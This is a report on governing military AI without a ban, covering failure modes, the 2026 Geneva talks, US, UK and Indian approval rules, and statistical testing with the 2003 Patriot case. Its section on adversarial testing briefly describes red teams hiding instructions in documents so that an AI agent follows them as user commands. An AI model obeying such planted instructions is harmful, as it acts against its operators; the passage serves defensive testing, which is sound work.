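# Managing the risks of military AI without a ban: safety institutions, transparency, checks on pace and rewards for compliant manufacturers

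## What can go wrong with military AI, and why look beyond a ban?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence or command. Armies have automated parts of this work for decades. The newer systems differ because they use machine learning, in which a program called a model derives its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such models can do things that no one knows how to write rules for, but their mistakes are harder to predict. Armed forces now use them in three main ways.

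One is in autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A probable example is the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia has used widely in Ukraine. It is a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into its target. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list it among the AI weapons already in combat, though they say only that it "reportedly" chooses targets by AI. Weapons that choose their own targets still seem uncommon. Even activists who want them banned say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

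Decision-support systems are much more common. These recommend targets, plans or assessments to a person who formally decides. Israel's military used two of them, Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"), to find targets in Gaza. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) says that such tools took the military from finding 50 new targets a year to finding 100 a day.

Third, and most recently, militaries have used language models, the technology behind chatbots, in planning and command. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model when it began operations in Iran at the end of February 2026. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since late 2025) has given leading AI models to millions of its personnel.

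### How the failures arise

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers train or test a model and those in which troops use it. Suppose engineers train a model on pictures of military vehicles in forests. Training favours any pattern that distinguishes the vehicles from their background, which could be the contrast of dark metal against leaves rather than the vehicles' shape. In a desert that contrast disappears, but the model still produces an answer for every picture, and it may label a civilian lorry as a tank. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also give a subtler example, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. The developers tune the model after each test, which fits it a little more closely to Europe. Its test scores rise, but it then performs badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

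Drift is a change in a system's performance after fielding, caused by a change in the model or its surroundings. For example, an enemy may repaint its vehicles, or a supplier's update may fix one error and introduce another. The original test results then no longer reflect how the system performs in the field. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry in particular about models that advise commanders, because these can drift without operators being able to tell. A bad forecast of an enemy's plans reads much like a good one, and the events that would expose it may come weeks later.

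Neural networks, the usual kind of model, are opaque because they turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numbers set during training. No single number corresponds to a rule that a person could read and check. The operator can therefore see that the system has classified something as hostile, but not why. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an engagement system picks a lethal target because of faulty sensors, and the operator cannot override it in time. Opacity also makes such errors harder to investigate afterwards. Engineers can replay the inputs and reproduce the error, but without knowing its cause they cannot be confident that they have fixed it.

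Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. It can grow out of sensible behaviour, since people check less when the system is usually right and checking takes time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. Experiments on overtrust have had similar results. Requiring a human to approve every strike then adds little protection against the system's errors.

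The last failure is unintended escalation. In a hypothetical case from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, soldiers fire warning shots at an autonomous patrol across a tense border. The system classifies the shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends that its own side do so. The soldiers cannot tell whether the response came from a software error or an order, so they treat it as ordered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a slower route to escalation that requires no malfunction. Because nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter, governments err on the side of overestimating them, rivals match the investment, and some states may even look for a conflict in which to test what they have bought.

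These failures make each other worse. Distribution shift can produce a wrong label, opacity hides the reason for it, and a hurried officer approves it. Mistakes also become harder to catch as the number of targets grows. If one recommended target in ten were wrong (nobody outside the Israeli military knows the real figure for Lavender or the Gospel), reviewers would have five mistakes to catch in a year at 50 targets a year, but ten every day at 100 targets a day, with far less time for each target.

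### Which systems need extra oversight

Policy debates tend to sort military AI by labels such as "fully autonomous" or "human in the loop". Simmons-Edler and colleagues would sort it by behaviour instead, and put a system under enhanced oversight when it meets both of these criteria:

1. The system needs machine learning in order to function, and this brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or degrading in unfamiliar environments.
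2. At least one capability that requires machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

They argue that labels such as "autonomous weapon" cover the wrong systems. One influential definition requires a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations with no human intervention, which excludes most of what armies own or will soon own. The US definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and critics say this is so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A system's label can also change during a mission, because some loitering munitions switch between waiting for human approval and acting alone. Systems that advise commanders may also influence who is killed without counting as weapons.

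The criteria give more sensible answers. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar, attacks without an operator's approval, but the criteria exclude it because its simple tracking functions make it predictable. They cover Lavender, even though a human signs off. A language model that drafts supply requests would be exempt unless someone asked it to rank targets.

The criteria have weak points. "Some degree of autonomy" is not much more exact than the labels it replaces. Somebody has to test a model to know whether it degrades in unfamiliar surroundings, but the criteria are supposed to trigger that testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave the detailed thresholds to a voluntary consortium of states. Still, the criteria seem good enough for deciding which systems to examine closely, and they cover systems already in the field.

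### What Geneva decided

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have held expert meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to its chair in a UN transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, had considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating binding rules. The convention's review conference in Geneva that November had to decide whether to begin those negotiations.

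On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference gave its expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. States put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable that ended in 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo XIV also backed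 the push.

The United States, Russia and Israel had signalled reluctance beforehand, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and its delegates argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. The report on ABC News gives a blunter explanation, that the leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to develop them.

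The convention works by consensus, so any one party can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this affected the text. It was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The commentary is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific and the outcome matches other reports. At the start of the week, a clear majority favoured negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".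 Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed by half past three.

The majority gave way at each step because it wanted an agreement and Russia could do without one. The same imbalance will hold in 2028, since the expert group must also work by consensus. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, nonetheless called the result a "significant step forward", and states have now at least agreed to draft a text.

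### The case for a ban and the case for existing law

The word "ban" covers several proposals. Guterres has called for a global ban on autonomous weapons. The UN and the ICRC made a narrower joint appeal in August 2026. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they asked for a treaty prohibiting weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people.

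The case for a ban is partly moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot fix this. A second argument is that the laws of war rely on a commander who makes sure that force is lawful and answers for it, and no court can hold a machine to account. Campaigners also want rules in place before these weapons spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, expects them to spread because they are easy to buy or even build, unlike nuclear arms. But this also counts against a ban, since the criminal groups and other non-state actors she has in mind would not sign a treaty.

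Those who think existing law is enough point out that it applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. Attackers must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check that each new weapon can be used lawfully. US policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, adds testing, operator training and robust design without requiring direct human control of every use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this approach where a defence has to react faster than a person can, or where a swarm has too many parts for anyone to follow. Defenders of this view can also point to human error, since Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.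 If a machine made fewer such mistakes, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. A state that accepts limits while its rivals refuse them may also lose a war.

The majority in Geneva replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Sullivan's discussion of Gaza gives this reply some force. Lawyers assess proportionality one strike at a time, so a system that finds many more lawful targets allows many more strikes in which some civilian harm is permissible. Total deaths can then rise steeply even if every strike is lawful.

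But a ban on autonomous weapons would not address that problem either, because Lavender and the Gospel leave the formal decision to a person. It also would not cover a language model that helps to plan a campaign. Existing law has a different gap. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, but a commander can obey it only by knowing how the system will behave, and distribution shift, drift and opacity prevent the commander from knowing this. So whichever camp won the argument, someone would still have to find out whether a given system works and keep it out of use if it does not.

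### Why the usual pressures are weak

Customers, courts and regulators do part of that work for most products. Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues that these pressures are weak or even reversed in defence. His essay responds to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and mistakes are expensive. They make an exception for military AI, which Sullivan calls "abnormal".

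Defence firms have few buyers, so they may face less market pressure to make their products reliable. If many of the thousands of possible customers for accounting software hold back until it is reliable, the firm selling it has to make it reliable. A firm that makes targeting software sells to its own government and perhaps some allies. Sullivan points out that private firms decide separately when to adopt AI, while the Pentagon can push its whole organisation to adopt it at once. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. Concentrated buying could also improve safety, since a dominant customer that wanted safety would be well placed to insist on it.

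Secrecy removes another check. A judge can catch a legal citation that a chatbot invented, but the evidence of a targeting system's error may be classified, and governments can keep a case out of court by invoking state secrets or limits on their liability. Often the military itself does not know who was in the building it hit. Sullivan adds that officers have reasons to record an uncertain strike as a success.

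The harm also falls largely on outsiders. Taxpayers pay for projects that fail. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. Civilians in the war zone suffer the most and have no say in what an army buys. Sullivan's other example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme through which the government-backed accelerator Brave1 lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. The companies get performance data almost immediately, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk.

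That example also shows a limit to the argument. The soldiers at risk belong to the army that runs the trials, and an army has strong reason to get rid of weapons that kill its own troops or miss the enemy. That incentive is weakest when a failure hurts only people outside the army, or when nobody finds out about it.

A treaty is unlikely before 2028, if one comes at all. Governments have four tools that do not depend on one: institutions that decide what is safe to deploy, channels for telling others about failures and dangers, checks on the pace of development, and rewards for manufacturers that meet safety requirements.

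## Who decides today whether a military AI system may be used?

In most armed forces, the officials who approve other weapons also approve military AI. A few countries have added checks for autonomy or for AI, and the American checks are the best documented. Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a loitering munition that recognises targets using a model trained on pictures of air-defence launchers. An operator gives the munition a search area and a time limit. It flies to the area, looks for launchers and dives into the first one it recognises.

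The US rules for autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and an advisory working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive sets out which weapons need a senior review on top of the usual approvals. It neither forbids nor permits any type of weapon, according to Lawfare.

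### Which weapons need senior review

Senior review applies to autonomous weapon systems, so officials first have to classify the munition. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and home in on a target by itself, but an operator must first have selected that individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as such a group. The imaginary munition attacks any launcher of the right type, so it is autonomous and needs review. Adding a second mode in which it waits for an operator's approval would not change this, because the directive also covers weapons that have both modes.

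The company could avoid the review by removing the free-search mode and offering the same munition for use only against launchers that an operator has picked. The munition would still use the same recognition model, with the same error rate. Commanders would need approval to use the weapon more freely later, but its category depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, not on how reliable the model is.

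The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, but not munitions built to attack. Most of the exempt weapons are defensive systems that an operator supervises and can stop, and that fire at objects rather than people, such as guns protecting a base or a crewed ship from a missile barrage. The Department of Defense's 2012 version limited this exemption to defending crewed sites and platforms, and the 2023 revision extended it to defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon.

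### Two rounds of approval

Breaking Defense notes that laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments need no senior approval. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, when the Pentagon commits to engineering it in earnest, and again before fielding. Any one of them can stop it at either stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
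| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | A demonstration that the finished controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later changes | No separate requirement | Monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use; proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
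| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The munition is required to break off its attack or go back to the operator for instructions if it cannot complete the attack within the area and time that its commander intended. The company could not avoid the second round by labeling its first few hundred munitions as prototypes, because fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use.

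Other requirements leave nearly everything to the reviewers' judgement. The design must minimise failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and gives no figure. Three officials could approve a recogniser that mistakes one lorry in 50 for a launcher, or reject one that mistakes one in 500, and either decision would comply with the directive.

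In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. But the waiver covers only the senior review, and the duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. Congress now requires notice of each waiver. A newer Barrier Removal Board has its own power to waive Pentagon requirements.

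How the review works in practice is less clear. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps the weapons that would need review were still experimental, or developers designed their weapons to avoid it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official statement ruling it out. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials would refuse a weapon that the army or navy badly wanted.

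### The directive at the end of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

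The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations point out that it gives responsibility for the use of AI to the military chain of command rather than to outside regulators. An update along these lines could change the standards considerably, but it would be unlikely to give anyone outside the Pentagon the power to refuse a weapon.

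Some members of Congress want the review process written into law because the Pentagon can change its own directive at any time if it notifies Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a provision in its draft of the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also make "appropriate" human judgment more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's draft was less detailed and mostly told the Pentagon to update the directive itself. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's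 *S. 4697* (2026).

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither version was law, so the senior review still depended on Pentagon policy.

### What a legal review can settle

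Legal weapons reviews are older than the directive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one for every new weapon. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about 20 are known to carry out such reviews regularly, though others may do so without announcing it. The United States has not joined, but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. They can largely settle the last point for an artillery shell from accuracy test data, and their answer holds for years. For the loitering munition, it depends on how well the recogniser distinguishes launchers from lorries in the places where the army will fight. Lawyers cannot work that out from the design, so the reliability of their opinion depends on the quality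 of the tests.

If the enemy starts draping its launchers in netting and the company retrains the recogniser on new pictures, the airframe and warhead stay the same, but the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications as well as of new weapons. Lawyers can also attach conditions, such as limiting the munition to open desert or requiring a new legal opinion after each retraining. But they cannot settle whether the latest version still behaves like the one they cleared. If the company retrains the model every week, a review that takes months will always concern an old version.

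A legal review establishes that a weapon can be used lawfully, but even a perfect review would not clear any particular attack. Before each attack, the commander still has to judge who else is near the target.

### How Britain and India differ

The United Kingdom carries out legal reviews under Article 36 and also has wider rules for AI. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each main defence organisation must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams assess a system's risks and gather assurance (evidence and argument that it is safe and reliable enough for its stated use) from design through to service. Riskier systems must be approved by more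 senior people, up to ministers.

Removing the free-search mode would therefore help the company much less in Britain. The munition would still contain AI that helps to direct lethal force, and the project team would still have to assess that risk. The British rules would also cover a targeting tool like Lavender, which the American senior review does not cover. But they are internal policy, like Directive 3000.09, and everyone who can refuse a system under them works for or runs the ministry that wants it. A project team that underestimates its own project's risk will also send it to a less senior approver.

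India has published criteria for judging AI but ties them less closely to a decision on whether a system may be used. In October 2024 its armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, which covers reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators a common basis for examining a system, but no public rule appears to require a good evaluation before the system is fielded. The power to refuse a system comes from ordinary procurement, in which the service that would use the munition runs trials and can reject it, and a council chaired by the defence minister decides on major purchases. India has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it.

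An Indian general who distrusts the recogniser can still reject the munition after a trial, and may have better reasons for doing so than an official in Washington with a complete file. But the general does not have to check for AI-specific problems such as distribution shift, so a munition that performs well on the test range may be approved without anyone looking for them.

### Retraining, advice and "appropriate" judgment

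Under the American directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining the recogniser to see through netting might change millions of numbers in the model but hardly alter its behaviour, while a much smaller change could make it mistake fuel lorries for launchers. A broadly worded first approval would also cover more later changes. If a weapon's owner is unsure whether a change needs a new review, the working group gives advice only on request.

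The directive separately requires tests to ensure that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, so the gap is in senior approval. Drift is harder to handle, because new enemy camouflage can ruin the munition's performance even if nobody has modified it, and only the monitoring regime would then reveal the problem. A useful definition of "substantial" would probably have to refer to behaviour, such as how many objects in a fixed test set the new model labels differently from the old one.

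Decision-support systems are a larger omission. Suppose the Pentagon takes the recogniser out of the munition and runs it on a server, where it searches drone footage and recommends launchers to an officer as targets. The officer approves one and sends a semi-autonomous munition to hit it. No senior review is required, even though the same model found the same launcher, because the software does not count as a weapon and the munition is not autonomous. If the officer approves recommendations after barely looking at them, this arrangement differs little in practice from the original munition.

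One remedy is to change what counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as one. This would tie review more closely to the risk, but it could send a great deal of software to the same three officials, who would either delay it or sign without reading much. A more modest House proposal, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. That looks like the better starting point, though guidelines alone do not give anyone the power to refuse a system.

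Critics also object that nobody has defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the vagueness is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, which explained that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while the operator of the loitering munition may have half an hour. If a person had to approve every shot, the crew might not fire in time to save the ship, but a rule loose enough for the crew would require too little of the munition's operator.

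That is a good reason not to set one level for all weapons, but it does not justify leaving each weapon without its own. Reviewers could record limits on how large an area the munition may search and how old the intelligence may be when it strikes, and testers could then check whether units keep to them. The directive does not require such figures. The Senate committee's draft would help by requiring controls and records that inspectors can look for. But having a stop button does not show that an operator is exercising judgment, because an operator who trusts the machine too much will not press it.

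### Updating the definitions or replacing them

Supporters of flexible rules can point to how long the directive went without a major update. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 revision was the first major update since 2012. Machine learning changed enormously in that time. A duty to test weapons realistically against an adapting enemy still made sense in 2023, but technical thresholds written in 2012 for hand-coded target recognition would have been a poor fit for learned models.

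But flexibility has confused the people who have to apply the rules. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were banned, while campaigners outside imagined a secret stockpile. Vague rules can therefore also hold back weapons that the Pentagon would have approved, so supporters of faster fielding have their own reason to want clearer rules.

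Tan would keep the directive's basic categories and make them more exact, beginning with "specific target group". In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a swarm that the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous is choosing among whatever tanks it finds, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.

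Tan also wants the update to cover AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might gather intelligence, propose an attack and assign drones to it, so that the autonomy lies in the network rather than in any one weapon. The current definitions start with a weapon that someone activates, and it is unclear where such an agent would fit.

Tan's case for updating the existing categories rather than replacing them is persuasive, partly because they separate weapons that need different treatment. Replacing them would also reopen arguments that have stalled international talks for more than a decade. With clearer categories, more of the right systems would reach the three officials, who would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and whether to trust the test results.

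## How can a system be tested when its behaviour changes with its surroundings?

Suppose the three officials receive a test report on the imaginary loitering munition. Testers ran 3,000 trials over a desert range, using a version that pulls up before impact, and it never targeted a lorry. The officials have to decide how much they can infer from these results about how the munition would behave in a war.

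Anyone reviewing a system's test results should start by checking what the testers counted as a failure. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system can reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking nearby civilians into account. If the testers counted only wrong targets as failures, they would record an attack on a real launcher parked beside a full bus as a success.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

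If each trial independently has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the munition fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials like these.

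Smaller tests prove much less. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and 50 with a rate as high as 5.8%. Very strict targets soon require an impractical amount of testing. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) estimates that a driverless car would have to cover 844 million miles without a failure to meet one such target. Even allowing for the safety factor of two included in that figure, no army will test munitions on anything like that scale.

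Testers also have to fix the number of trials in advance. If the munition fails on trial 2,000, they cannot keep testing until they get a long enough run without failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that extending a test in this way raises the chance of passing an unsafe system. Testers should instead report the failure and make a weaker claim. One failure in 3,000 trials supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 630.

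Supporters of faster fielding fairly complain that a test allowing no failures also rejects good systems. A munition that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as reliable as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would be fairer. Testers can also use sequential methods, which let them stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* reports that one such method cut the number of robot trials by up to 32% without making the conclusions less reliable.

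Independent trials are hard to achieve. If the testers used the same dozen vehicles in the same valley, their 3,000 trials may provide little more evidence than a few dozen independent ones. Trials can also share an operator or a camera setting, in which case one lucky choice inflates all their results.

### When the war differs from the test

Even when trials are independent, the 3/n bound holds only for the mix of situations that the testers sampled. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which uses the same bound for software, states that the bound requires testers to know exactly how often each situation will occur in use.

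Suppose that in one combat encounter out of ten the vehicles are under camouflage netting, which nobody tested, and that the munition fails in 20% of those encounters. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 in the rest. Its overall failure rate is then

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0209,

or about 2%. This is roughly 20 times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. Another 30,000 clean trials in the open desert would not help, because the netting alone accounts for nearly all of the failures. But just 15 trials with netting would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. An army with a limited test budget should usually spend it on variety rather than on repetition.

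Testers can correct for a known difference between conditions on the test range and conditions in war. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to estimate how often each condition occurs in real use and re-weight the test results to match. This is difficult even for civilian systems, and in war the enemy can deliberately change how often each condition occurs. Once the enemy notices that netting works, it will put netting on everything. If nine in ten encounters involved netting, the same munition would fail 18% of the time.

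### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. All three crew members aboard the two aircraft died. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes a third incident, in which a crew took cover and left its Patriot running automatically. The system targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

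Patriot's classification software followed rules that people had written, so machine learning did not cause its errors. But the software was used in a war very different from the one its designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of fighting, Patriot units faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units monitoring the sky, there were perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

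If each sortie counts as one trial, two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000. A system with that failure rate would have an 86% chance of completing 3,000 test trials without a failure. But two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, and an army that tests only against the rate per sortie can be badly surprised by the rate per engagement.

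The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how one of these mistakes happened. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had no codes for the backup identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

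*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of earlier operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects it tracked. Developers did not fully fix this, and the warning did not reach the people who trained the crews, so more trials alone would not have helped much. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

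The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, giving batteries a better picture of the airspace and letting operators control more of the firing process. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British called for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Hawley reports that when the Army later tested new Patriot software written to fix the problems, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

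### Tests and arguments before fielding

Testing should begin with a stated operating envelope, a list of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the munition, this might be open desert in daylight, with two named types of launcher and no netting. Testers can use the envelope to rule out plainly unsuitable missions and decide which conditions to sample, but it cannot cover a condition that nobody thought to list. Patriot's designers, for example, might have listed weather and missile types but forgotten the number of friendly aircraft. In the United States, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the core rules for buying software are not very specific about operating envelopes or changed conditions, and that separate guidance on testing AI supplies the missing detail.

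Stress tests then change the conditions, inside the envelope and a little beyond it. Testers can add dust, fading light, damaged launchers or a new model of lorry and see where performance collapses. They should keep some of the terrain secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to the test. These tests are weakest at finding failures caused by combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with only two settings each can combine in 1,024 ways, so testers usually cover only pairs or small groups and can miss a failure that requires four conditions at once.

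Tests should also include operators working at the pace they will keep in war. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) cites press reports that some Israeli officers in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each recommended target. It is unclear how typical this was, but a trial that gave those officers ten minutes per target would overstate how many errors they catch at that pace.

In adversarial tests, a team plays the enemy and tries to fool the system. It might heat a lorry's engine, build decoy launchers or paint patterns that confuse the recogniser. If the system is an AI agent built on a language model, the team can hide instructions in a document that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. These tests can find weaknesses that random sampling would almost always miss. But they do not show how often the system fails, and a team that finds nothing may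 just have lacked time or imagination.

A safety case brings the results together in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep each case up to date until the system is scrapped. The case for the munition might start from the claim that it will attack the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 desert missions. That claim depends on the recogniser being accurate enough, commanders keeping the munition inside its envelope, and the munition breaking off when it should. Each of these needs its own evidence, and the argument has to explain why results from the range should hold in combat.

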